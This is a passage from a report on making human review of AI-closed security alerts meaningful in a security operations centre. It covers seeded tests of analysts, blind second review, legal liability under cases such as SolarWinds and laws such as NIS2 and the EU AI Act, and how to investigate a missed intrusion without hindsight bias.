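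A manager should, however, talk to an analyst who scores 0 out of 20, because even the top of the confidence interval for that score is only 17%. The manager should start by asking whether the analyst has the time and permissions to do the job.

#### Comparing seeds with ordinary closures

A catch rate means little unless the SOC compares it with how often analysts reopen ordinary closures, because an analyst who reopens every alert will catch every seed. If analysts reopen 5% of the seeds and 5% of everything else, their approval doesn't indicate whether a closure was correct, and the sign-off is a formality. In Microsoft's trial, analysts reopened 54% of the wrong closures and 14% of the correct ones, so their review was weak but not a formality.

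Seeding also changes the behavior it measures. An analyst who signs about 125 closures a week, including one seed, sees attacks far more often than they would from the AI's mistakes alone. This probably has the benefit of keeping analysts more alert, but the measured catch rate holds only while the seeding continues. A SOC that tests its analysts for a month and then stops can't assume they will keep catching errors at the same rate.

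### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another analyst investigates a random sample of closures that a person has approved, without seeing the AI's verdict or the first analyst's decision. The SOC samples approved closures because it wants to know what the sign-off added, whereas the random audit described earlier measures the AI's mistakes.

The method uses real alerts, so the SOC doesn't have to fabricate any. But the sample will contain too few missed attacks to estimate a catch rate. As in the random audit, the SOC can instead count closures that the AI's evidence did not justify.

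For example, suppose second reviewers investigate 300 signed closures and then compare their findings with the AI's card. They find that 60 closures lacked proper support and that the first analysts had noted the problem on 9 of these, or 15% (95% interval about 7% to 27%). Even if nearly all 300 alerts were harmless, the analysts were clearly not checking the AI's evidence.

The second reviewer can also be wrong, so when the two analysts disagree, a senior analyst should settle the case without knowing who reached which conclusion.

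### Surveillance, extra work and gaming

Analysts may reasonably object that seeded tests treat them as suspects, especially if a manager introduces the tests in secret and uses the scores in pay reviews. Sterz and colleagues note that feeling accountable may make people more attentive or only more stressed. A SOC can reduce the harm by announcing the programme without revealing which alerts are tests, showing each analyst their own results privately, and giving managers only the team's figures. Small samples are another reason to withhold individual scores from managers, because a ranking based on 20 seeds per analyst would mostly reflect luck. Timing data needs similar limits because it can reveal when somebody took a break, which is not evidence of how well they reviewed an alert.

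Tests also take time. If 42 analysts each review one seed a week, at 2 minutes a review, the reviews take less than an hour and a half in total. Preparing the seeds takes longer. If ten or so analysts get the same case, the SOC needs about four new cases a week, which adds eight hours at a guess of two hours each. The total is under 1% of the 1,680 hours that analysts work each week in the staffing plan. Staged attacks could take much longer to prepare, so a small SOC might run a few each quarter and accept a wide interval.

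Gaming is the hardest of these problems to prevent. Analysts who share a case will talk about it, and they may learn to recognise seeds from a test account's name or an odd timestamp. Managers can also game the test by planting attacks too obvious to miss. It helps to have somebody outside the SOC's management, such as the penetration testers, choose the cases. If the team catches more seeds but the blind review still turns up as many overlooked unsupported closures as before, analysts have probably learned to spot the seeds.

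The most dangerous reaction is for an analyst to mistake a real attack for a test and respond slowly. Analysts therefore have to treat every alert as real until the person who keeps the list of tests tells them otherwise.

### When a test fails

A low score doesn't reveal its own cause. The SOC should go through the missed seeds with the analysts soon afterwards, using the timing and access logs, and sort them by what went wrong:

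| What happened | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst approved in less than the minimum reading time | Too many closures, or habit | Volume, pace and length of sign-off blocks |
| The analyst tried to check but couldn't open the log | Missing permissions | Access rights |
| The analyst opened the right record and misread it | Lack of skill | Training on similar errors |
| The analyst had doubts but approved anyway | Overruling the AI has a cost | Targets, forms and the manager's reactions |

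Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that training people on a system's errors can help them recognise such errors later. This training won't help an analyst who has five seconds to review each alert.

Giving analysts fewer closures to sign can reduce rushed approvals but let more wrong closures through. Suppose analysts sign 760 closures a day at 2 minutes each and catch 55% of the wrong ones. The SOC then halves the number to 380 and allows 4 minutes for each, and the catch rate rises to 80%. If the SOC picks the 380 at random, they will contain about half the wrong closures, so analysts will catch about 40% of the total, down from 55%. Analysts will catch more than before only if the 380 contain more than about 69% of the wrong closures (55 divided by 80). The SOC therefore has to keep the riskiest alerts in the queue or find enough analyst hours to give every closure the extra time.

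If more time doesn't help, the SOC should change how sign-off works. It could hide the AI's verdict until the analyst has recorded a view, which Sterz and colleagues suggest to keep a reviewer's judgment independent. That takes longer per alert, so analysts would review fewer closures. Alternatively, it could stop requiring individual approval for low-risk alerts and spend the time on more blind audits. Either way, it should repeat the test with new seeds before relying on the change.

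Some SOCs will lack the resources for a review that works. They should then stop calling the approval step sign-off and label those tickets like any other unreviewed closure, without an analyst's name. If analysts were reopening wrong closures no more often than correct ones, the SOC loses no protection by dropping their approval, and they gain time for work that might catch an intruder. Dropping it also removes the false sense of security that Green warns about. A manager who sees 760 signatures a day may believe that people are checking the AI. Once those closures are labelled as unreviewed, somebody has to decide whether the organisation can accept the risk.

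## Deciding in advance who answers for a missed intrusion

When an analyst signs off on closing an alert that turns out to be a real attack, several people may have to answer for it. One CISO asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible. The CISO added that customers who lose their files to ransomware because of an AI's mistake won't care about the technology but will "want accountability."

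*It is Not Yet Another Tool* states that an analyst must close the ticket and bear responsibility for the decision, even if the AI supplied wrong information. Most analysts in the university SOC it describes were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week. A student can explain which logs they opened, but can't compensate anyone for a breach and didn't decide how many analysts the university would hire.

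### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the payroll login described earlier was a real intruder, who spent a month reading the clerk's email and then redirected the staff's salaries. The AI had proposed closing the alert and an analyst had agreed. "Who was responsible?" could then mean any of four things:

- Who did the work? The agent investigated the alert and the analyst reviewed its verdict.
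- Who answers for it inside the firm? Somebody has to explain to senior management why the firm handled such alerts this way, and must have the power to change it.
- Who is legally liable? A court or regulator may order somebody to pay compensation or a fine, and that will usually be a company.
- Who gets the blame? Colleagues, customers and journalists may settle on a culprit long before anyone has read the logs.

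Calling the analyst "responsible for the closure" in a policy settles none of the four. The firm can decide the first two itself. It can't transfer its legal liability to an analyst by naming them in a ticket, and it has limited influence over blame.

### The analyst

An analyst who misses an attack risks a warning, a lost bonus or dismissal. How far an employer can go depends on the contract and local employment law. A false record is much more dangerous for the analyst than an honest mistake, because the employer can discipline them for recording a check they never made, whether or not the alert was an attack.

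An analyst is unlikely to be held personally liable for an honest mistake. Under American and British law, an employer is generally liable for negligence by its employees in the course of their work, and an injured customer has good reason to sue the company, which is party to the contract and has more money. An employer could in principle try to recover the loss from the analyst, but German labour courts restrict this. An employee there normally pays nothing for slight negligence and only a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, though they can owe much more for gross negligence.

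An analyst who hides a breach or helps an intruder faces greater risk. Freelance analysts also have less protection, because they contract with the customer directly. They should check whether they have promised to cover the customer's losses and whether their insurance would pay.

### The security chief and the SolarWinds case

The best-known attempt to hold a security chief personally liable followed an attack on the American software company SolarWinds. In 2020, intruders widely believed to work for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to its Orion software, giving them potential access to thousands of customers. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded American companies, sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown. According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025), it was the SEC's first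 cybersecurity case against a CISO.

The SEC mainly accused SolarWinds and Brown of misleading investors about the company's security. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including a claim that SolarWinds lacked proper procedures for reporting incidents to management. The company had misclassified two incidents, but the judge held that two such errors did not amount to "systemic deficiencies". The ruling is mildly reassuring for a SOC that has wrongly closed a few alerts, though another court might treat a known and persistent miss rate differently.

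The surviving claims concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which made specific assertions about passwords and access controls. To win at trial, the SEC would have had to prove that the company and Brown deceived investors knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* notes that Brown had not drafted the statement and that the company published it for customers almost a year before selling shares to the public.

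On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", which means it can't bring the same claims against SolarWinds or Brown again. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC described this as an exercise of discretion that doesn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case, so the dismissal sets no rule for other security chiefs. Tannenbaum and colleagues expect executives to remain exposed to other regulators and private lawsuits, particularly over misleading statements and failures of oversight.

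Even if the SEC had won, CISOs would not have become liable simply for missing an intrusion, because the surviving claims were about what the company told people. Similarly, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, in 2022 for covering up a breach. A CISO who lets AI close alerts without human review should therefore read the company's website and sales contracts. If they promise that "our analysts review every alert", the company needs to change either that wording or how it handles alerts.

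### The organisation and its board

The EU's NIS2 directive puts some duties directly on the people who run an organisation. It covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport, as well as makers of machinery, electronics and vehicles. Article 20 requires each country to ensure that an organisation's management body approves its cybersecurity measures, oversees them, takes training, and can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for "essential" organisations, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones.

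NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, so missing an attack doesn't by itself breach it. But those measures include incident handling, and a policy that lets AI close thousands of alerts without human review is probably significant enough to need the board's approval. The board will find it hard to show that it oversaw the policy if nobody told it the miss rate.

Financial firms face stricter rules. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the management body bears "ultimate responsibility" for managing technology risk. A bank that outsources its monitoring remains fully responsible for complying with DORA. New York's financial regulator requires firms to state each year whether they comply with its cybersecurity rules, and both the CISO and the most senior executive must sign the statement.

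British regulators can also fine individual managers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. It found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly. A manager who accepts a triage vendor's accuracy figure without testing it is making a similar mistake, although Abarca's case did not involve an intrusion or AI.

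### Whether the EU AI Act requires human review

European practitioners disagree about what the law requires. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that there were no regulations "at all", while an engineer considered regulations "showstoppers" for automation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so a SOC first has to find out whether its triage agent is one.

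The most likely route is Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. However, the European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* says that an AI system that monitors an energy grid's networks for intruders and alerts security staff is not high-risk, as long as it operates independently of the systems that control the grid. It does classify a system as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions about stability or shutdowns.

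An ordinary SOC triage agent therefore falls outside these oversight duties, even at a power company. Two additions could change that.

The first is power over physical equipment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety function" to systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. But the amended definition also covers a component whose failure would endanger people or property. A lawyer could argue that this includes an agent able to disconnect a water plant's controllers. The exclusion for cybersecurity supports the opposite reading, so a plant operator should get legal advice before giving an agent that power.

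Annex III of the EU AI Act also lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Providers can exempt some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that this exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, for instance by assessing their reliability or performance at work. If a triage product also uses AI to rank analysts by how carefully they review alerts, that feature could be high-risk even though the triage is not.

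The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The European Commission invited comments on its draft guidelines until 23 July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding in any case, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (*Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026).

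Like any organisation that uses AI, a SOC must take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy". The 2026 amendments softened this duty, which originally required organisations to ensure that literacy. Training analysts on the agent's typical errors would be a sensible way to comply. Beyond that, a European SOC that wants human review of AI closures will mostly have to justify it under NIS2, DORA or its own risk assessment.

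### Monitoring providers and AI vendors

The vendor usually accepts the least liability for a missed intrusion, even though it knows the most about how the agent works. Software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses and cap liability for other losses at about a year's fees. If a firm pays $100,000 a year for an agent that closes an alert about an attack causing $5 million in losses, such a cap limits the firm's claim to 2% of the loss. Some security companies also offer breach warranties, which pay up to a fixed sum after certain attacks. These warranties often have conditions, such as having the vendor's software on every machine, and the customer may discover that it has not met them.

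In *AI Governance in the SOC*, Camilotti describes how everyone can assume that somebody else has dealt with liability. The contract puts it on the customer, the board thinks the CISO is responsible, and the CISO thinks the legal department has checked the contract. Camilotti says this is true of most organisations with AI tools in their SOCs but offers no data. A firm can easily check whether it has this problem by asking its board, CISO and legal department.

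No lawsuit over an alert closed by AI seems to have reached a judgment yet, and Camilotti was still expecting the first prominent one. The closest cases concern ordinary security and IT suppliers. Insurers bring many of them, since after paying a customer's claim they can often sue whoever they think caused the loss.

In 2024, ransomware hit the staffing company CoWorx. Its insurer, Ace American, paid more than $500,000, then sued the data management company Congruity 360 and the security company Trustwave for failing to prevent or limit the attack. Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) reports the insurer's claim that Congruity never set up multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, although the contract clearly required it. Law360's *ACE AMERICAN INSURANCE COMPANY v. CONGRUITY 360, LLC et al* (2025) lists coverage of the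 filing but no ruling. The National Law Review (2025) reports that insurers increasingly look for such breaches of contract by outside security providers.

In February 2026, Delaware's highest court reversed a lower court and allowed insurers to pursue a contract claim against a software provider over the costs of a ransomware attack, as Mealey's' *Delaware High Court* (2026) reports. The decision only lets the claim continue. An IT services firm called All Copy Products faced a judgment of nearly $4 million in a case related to a client's 2021 email breach, then disputed coverage with its own insurer. The firm and the insurer agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit, IT Services Firm Settle Cyber Breach Coverage Case* (2026).

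Customers are also trying to get around liability caps by arguing that a vendor misrepresented its product, designed it negligently or failed to warn them. The lawyer Erin Illman describes these arguments in Bradley's *Erin Illman Quoted in Dark Reading* (2026). She also expects executives under pressure after a breach to blame suppliers, for instance by saying that a provider "missed indicators of compromise". A provider whose analysts sign off on AI closures should assume that a customer's lawyers will read those tickets.

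The CoWorx complaint suggests what to put in a contract. A promise to install multi-factor authentication is easy to test, whereas a vendor accused of failing to "detect threats" can reply that no product detects them all. A SOC will get more from specific promises:

- The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it replaces the model or changes its instructions.
- It keeps the searches, results and verdict for every closed alert for at least a year, and hands them over within 24 hours of a suspected breach.
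- It lets the customer test the agent with staged attacks and publish the miss rate to its own board and insurer.
- It reports any wrong closures at other customers that may affect this one.

These terms belong in writing. When the law firm Mastagni Holstedt sued its IT provider for more than $1 million after a ransomware attack, it relied on an oral agreement to provide monitoring, according to Halcyon's *MSP and Vendor Named in Lawsuit Following Ransomware Attack* (2024). Without written terms, both sides have to argue about what "monitoring" meant before anyone can decide whether the provider failed to do it.

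### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what the system did. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator shields the system and its makers from blame.

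A March 2018 crash in Arizona fits this description. An Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces.

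A SOC can put an analyst in the same position. The company chooses the agent, decides which logs the agent can search and sets the number of staff. If the company gives an analyst 36 seconds per closure, as in one of the staffing calculations above, the analyst's name will be on a decision that other people almost entirely determined.

The usual argument for putting someone's name on a decision is that nobody takes care over it otherwise. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) supports this with an experiment in which volunteers did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes erred. Volunteers who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid.

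But those volunteers had other instruments to check the aid against. Their results support making analysts answer for reviews they have the time and access to do, but give no reason to think that a signature makes anyone careful when checking is impossible. Elish objects to blaming people for things they didn't control, which is compatible with naming who is accountable. A SOC can meet much of her objection by naming the executives who control staffing and the closure policy, as well as the analyst who controls the review.

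### How fear of blame changes decisions

The manufacturing firm wanted to close an alert about an unusual login to an ordinary account if the chance of an attack was below 1 in 1,000. This threshold came from the closing rule used earlier, which compares the cost of an investigation with the loss it would avoid.

For an analyst who fears dismissal, escalating an alert might cause a moment's irritation, worth perhaps $1, while missing an attack could cost $20,000 in lost pay. The analyst is therefore safer escalating any alert with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attack. A senior colleague then gets many alerts that the firm would rather the analyst had closed.

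The same fear can have the opposite effect once the AI has called an alert harmless. An analyst who wrongly agrees with the AI has an excuse, which might reduce the personal cost to $1,000. Overruling the AI may mean filling in a form and facing questions, a personal cost of perhaps $5. The analyst's threshold for investigating is now a 1 in 200 chance of an intrusion, so they approve closures that the firm would want investigated.

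All these personal costs are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in a SOC, but research on doctors suggests that both parts of it are plausible. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania specialists in fields with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), people acting as jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too, so agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist some protection from blame.

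Defensive escalation creates a lot of extra work. In the staffing plan for 4,500 alerts a day, analysts sign off on 760 closures. If fear makes them escalate another 10% of these, their colleagues get 76 extra investigations. At 20 minutes each, those take about 25 hours, as much time as all the sign-off takes.

People who fear blame may also stop writing things down. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders worried during the case that security chiefs would stop documenting weaknesses, since the SEC could use honest internal assessments against them. An analyst has a similar reason to delete "user not identified" from a ticket.

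Recording the AI's miss rate creates a legal risk, because a plaintiff could quote a signed document in which an executive accepts that the AI will miss attacks. Not recording it is worse, because the AI will miss attacks either way, and without a record the company can't show that anyone weighed the risk. Tannenbaum and colleagues likewise advise companies to document practices that are reasonable for their level of risk. The record should therefore give the reasons for accepting the miss rate as well as the rate itself.

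### A worked allocation for one SOC

The organisation with 4,500 alerts a day can settle most questions about who answers for a missed intrusion before one happens. On a normal day, its analysts sign off on 760 AI closures, and another 3,190 alerts close without anyone looking at them.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies developing the most powerful AI models must separate four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people in each role enough staff, money and information. The code doesn't apply to SOCs, but the separation is worth copying because the person who runs the agent shouldn't be the only one who measures its performance.

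| Who | What they answer for | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Approving the closure policy and reviewing its results every quarter | Audit results that have not gone through the SOC manager first |
| Chief operating officer | Accepting the measured miss rate in writing | The budget to hire analysts and the power to pause the agent |
| CISO | Deciding which kinds of alert the AI may close, and keeping public claims accurate | Authority to stop automatic closure immediately |
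| SOC manager | The rota, the queue and prompt reports of any shortage | A way to reach the CISO at any hour |
| Analyst | The checks recorded on each ticket they sign | Time, training and access to the original logs |
| Internal audit, with the penetration testers | Choosing the audit sample and running the seeded tests | Independence from the SOC manager |
| AI vendor | Notice of changes and complete records of each verdict | Specific contract terms |

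Everyone except the vendor and the board also needs a named deputy, since intruders don't wait for people to come back from holiday.

#### Accepting the miss rate

The chief operating officer signs for the miss rate because that person can pay for more review and runs the operations that an attack would interrupt. The CISO chose the agent and may be inclined to defend it. In a smaller company, the chief executive could sign instead. The acceptance might read:

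> From 1 January to 31 March, the AI may close the alerts listed in the closure policy, about 3,190 a day, without human review. Last month, analysts reinvestigated 3,000 randomly chosen AI closures and found no missed attacks. In tests, they recognised 80% of planted attacks. We therefore cannot rule out an error rate of 1 in 800, or about 4 missed attacks a day among the alerts nobody sees. The AI missed 3 of 60 staged attacks (5%, with a plausible range of 1% to 14%). Reviewing every closure would require about 24 more analysts. I have decided not to hire them, and I accept the remaining risk. This acceptance ends early if the vendor replaces the model or an audit finds a missed attack.

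The figure of 24 extra staff comes from the staffing plan's assumptions. At two minutes each, 3,190 reviews take about 106 hours a day. With a fifth of each shift in reserve, that requires 17 more people on duty each day and about 24 more on the payroll. With this figure, the executive knows what the alternative would cost, and it is harder for anyone to claim later that the analysts should simply have been more careful.

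#### What the analyst's signature covers

The policy should define the signature in words that an analyst can see on the approval screen:

> I made the checks marked as done on this ticket and recorded any gaps I found. My signature does not cover checks marked as not done, the AI's reasoning, or the decision to let the AI handle this kind of alert.

In return, the organisation promises not to discipline an analyst merely because a properly recorded closure turns out to be an attack. The promise doesn't protect anyone who records a check they didn't make or ignores evidence they have seen. It can't bind a court or a regulator, but it removes much of the reason for analysts to protect themselves by escalating everything or agreeing with the AI. Analysts will only believe the promise if managers keep it the first time an attack gets through.

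#### When staffing falls below plan

The plan assumes 30 analysts on duty. If fewer come in, the escalated alerts and the audit still take 166.7 hours, and the SOC still needs to keep a fifth of its time in reserve. Sign-off gets whatever is left:

| Analysts on duty | Hours left for sign-off | Closures they can review at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25.3 | 760 |
| 29 | 18.9 | 567 |
| 28 | 12.5 | 375 |
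| 27 | 6.1 | 183 |
| 26 | None | None |

Just four absences use up all the time for sign-off. Without a rule, the remaining analysts would probably still try to approve all 760, signing for reviews they had no time to do.

Suppose the policy requires a signature on 500 of those closures, and the other 260 are optional. With 29 analysts, the SOC can drop some optional reviews and still cover the 500. With 28, it falls 125 short. The rule for that day could be:

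1. The SOC manager tells the CISO within an hour, with the number of closures that will go without review.
2. The 125 alerts stay open, and the manager calls in off-duty analysts or asks the outside monitoring provider for help.
3. If the shortage lasts more than a day, the CISO asks the chief operating officer either to pay for more people or to accept in writing that certain alerts may close unsigned.
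4. Any alert that closes this way carries the chief operating officer's decision and no analyst's name.

If the chief operating officer doesn't reply, the alerts stay open and the AI gets no extra authority. The backlog grows by 125 alerts a day, and the CISO reports it to the board if it reaches 500. Until somebody decides, the executive who has the request, not the analysts who had no time to look, is responsible for any attack among those alerts.

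## Investigating a missed intrusion and judging the people involved

Suppose one analyst approves an AI's closure of 600 alerts in an eight-hour shift. Three weeks later, criminals offer the company's customer files for sale. Investigators trace the theft to a remote-access program on an engineer's laptop and discover that the SOC had received an alert about it. The AI had classified the alert as harmless, and the analyst had approved the closure at 15:12.

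The ticket gives investigators a name within minutes. Finding out why the closure went through takes longer, and some of the evidence may disappear while people argue about the name. A sensible order of work is:

1. Save the AI's version, instructions, searches and evidence as they stood at the time.
2. Rebuild what the analyst could see at 15:12.
3. Count that shift's queue and the people available to handle it.
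4. Show the same case to other analysts without telling them how it ended.
5. Search for other alerts that the AI closed for the same bad reason.
6. Judge the people involved.

None of this should delay the responders removing the intruder. On the first day, they should also search the closed alerts for the intruder's known addresses, accounts and programs.

### Saving the AI's record

Running the alert through the agent again is a poor substitute for the original record. The vendor may have replaced the model since, and even the same model can give different answers to the same question. Newer information would also make the case easier, as in a replay test. If the agent escalates the alert this time, a manager could wrongly conclude that the analyst had been careless with an easy case.

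Somebody outside the SOC should make a copy that SOC staff can't alter. It should contain:

- the raw alert and the detection rule that raised it
- the model's version, settings and instructions, including any that analysts added
- every search the agent ran, with its time and result, and any search that failed
- the card as the analyst saw it
- the log of which records the analyst opened, and when
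- the rota, the queue counts and the closure policy for that day.

The company should also stop the automatic deletion of old logs and ask the vendor for its records at once.

Some agents' decisions are easier to reconstruct than others. Wei and colleagues log the exchanges between CORTEX's agents and their search tools, and the system carries nothing over from one alert to the next. If an agent learns from analysts' corrections, investigators also need the corrections it had received by the day it handled the alert.

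Camilotti recommends keeping a record of the AI's reasoning and expects regulators and courts to ask for it. Investigators need the written reasons because the analyst read them, even though they may not reflect how the AI reached its verdict.

Poor records allow conflicting accounts of an intrusion. In March 2023, attackers stole data on more than 6.6 million people from the British outsourcing company Capita. More than two years later, Capita told the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that its security software had stopped the first malicious process immediately. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned this, and the incident log did not make it clear. The ICO also could not establish whether staff had checked the rest of the network after isolating the first infected device, although Capita's instructions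 were to find out how far the attack had spread.

### What the analyst could have known

Investigators know how the story ended, so an earlier clue can look like an obvious warning. They should therefore record when each fact became available to the analyst. In the invented case, the list might look like this:

| Fact | Could the analyst have known it at 15:12? |
|---|---|
| The company's IT staff use this remote-access program | Yes, the AI's card mentioned it |
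| The engineer was on holiday when somebody installed it | Yes, but only by opening the staff calendar, which the AI had not searched |
| The program connected to an address that criminals use | No, the address reached the blocklists four days later |
| Somebody installed the same program on a second laptop | No, that happened at 17:40 |

Only the holiday counts against the review. Investigators then have to find out whether the analyst could access the calendar and whether the policy required anyone to check it.

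People often describe the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target as a case of ignored alarms. Wei and colleagues cite it to illustrate how easily overloaded analysts overlook critical signals. According to the Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), Target's FireEye software raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed a program for moving stolen data out of the network. The security team did not react, and it had not allowed the software to delete such programs automatically. Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December, ten days after data began to leave the network. The thieves took details of some 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million people.

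An alert that reached Target's staff had the generic name "malware.binary". The Senate staff thought the team might have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised many false alarms. They wrote their report from press coverage and expert analyses before Target finished its own investigation. Because the report doesn't give the number of alerts the team was handling, nobody can judge from it how much these alerts stood out at the time.

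Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) reports that Target's finance chief told senators the company was re-examining its judgments "with the benefit of hindsight". The chief information officer resigned in March 2014, and the chief executive left in May.

### Counting that shift's queue

An analyst who approved 600 closures in a 480-minute shift had an average of 48 seconds for each, even with no breaks. If the required checks take at least two minutes per alert, the analyst could have completed them for at most 240 alerts. Any analyst on that shift would therefore have approved at least 360 closures without completing the checks.

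A SOC can also estimate how many attacks an analyst with such a workload would miss. Suppose the AI is wrong in one closure out of 47,500, like the invented agent described earlier. An analyst who approves 600 closures a shift, for 220 shifts a year, would approve or review 132,000 closures, about 2.8 of which would be real attacks. If the analyst catches 55% of those, they would still miss slightly more than one a year. A single miss in a year is therefore roughly what the SOC should have expected from a reviewer of that ability, and is weak evidence that the analyst was careless.

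Investigators also need the figures for earlier months, because a manager may say the shift was exceptionally busy. Capita made a similar argument. Its detection software raised a high-priority alert at 08:00 on 22 March 2023, eight minutes after the attacker got in. About 50 minutes later, the SOC received a second alert because nobody had dealt with the first. At 12:21 the attacker logged in with an administrator account. Capita's target was to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but it isolated the infected device at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the first alert.

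High-priority alerts had doubled that month compared with the average for the previous six. But the ICO found that Capita had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of such alerts in every month since November 2022, and had done worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts. The SOC often had one analyst per shift, while the regulator considered three typical for a company of Capita's size. Managers knew about the problem and had asked for more money in September 2022. They got approval in January 2023, two months before the attack.

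The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have contained the intrusion. It fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million, down from the £45 million it had first proposed. The fines also covered weak controls that let the attacker move around the network, so the slow response accounts for only part of the total.

Two parts of the Capita decision matter to a SOC with an AI triage agent, although the case did not involve one and nobody at Capita wrongly closed the alert. Capita objected that its one-hour target was internal and not legally binding, but the regulator used it after checking it against the targets of 16 other providers. A company that writes a 30-minute limit into its closure policy should expect an investigator to use that limit in the same way. The regulator also thought that correctly configured detection software would have raised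 the alert to top priority when it recognised the malware. It treated the software's failure to do so as Capita's failure, and it would probably take a similar view of a wrong verdict from an AI agent.

### Showing the case to other analysts

Investigators can't correct for hindsight just by trying to be fair. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) told people how an obscure historical conflict had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than did people who hadn't been told, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it.

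The severity of an outcome can also affect experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, had 112 anaesthetists judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed temporary harm to permanent harm, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

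Warning people about hindsight bias may not do much to reduce it. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those deciding beforehand thought it should, while more than half of those told that the flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to. Instructions to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

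A better method is to show the case to people who don't know the outcome. The safety researcher James Reason describes a thought experiment called the substitution test, in which investigators consider whether a comparable person in the same circumstances would have acted differently. A SOC can run this as a real experiment because it has saved the card and the logs.

Suppose 20 analysts get the 15:12 alert among 19 ordinary closures, with the original card and 48 seconds for each. Another 20 get the same set and as much time as they want. The results might be:

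| Time allowed | Analysts who approve the wrong closure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 48 seconds per closure | 13 of 20 (65%) | 41% to 85% |
| No limit | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6% to 44% |

A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, so the pace probably contributed to the mistake. But four people approved the closure even without a time limit, so the card may also have been misleading. If 19 of 20 analysts had caught the attack in 48 seconds, investigators would have more reason to look at the individual, although even a good analyst sometimes misses an easy case.

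The test works only if the participants haven't guessed which case it is. After a serious breach, everyone in the SOC will be talking about remote-access programs, so the company may have to borrow analysts from its monitoring provider. Those analysts know less about the company, so investigators should give them whatever local knowledge the original reviewer had. Even then, participants probably concentrate harder than an analyst seven hours into a shift, so the results may make the case look easier than it was.

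### Searching for the same mistake elsewhere

The agent had noted that IT staff use the remote-access program and had not checked who installed it. It may have closed other alerts for the same reason. Investigators should look for closures that share:

- the same detection rule or the same reason on the card
- the same missing search or missing log
- the same version of the model or its instructions.

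Investigators should search the closures that colleagues signed and those that no person saw, as well as the 600 alerts that this analyst approved. If they re-examine only one person's work, they will find only that person's mistakes, and the analyst will look unusually careless.

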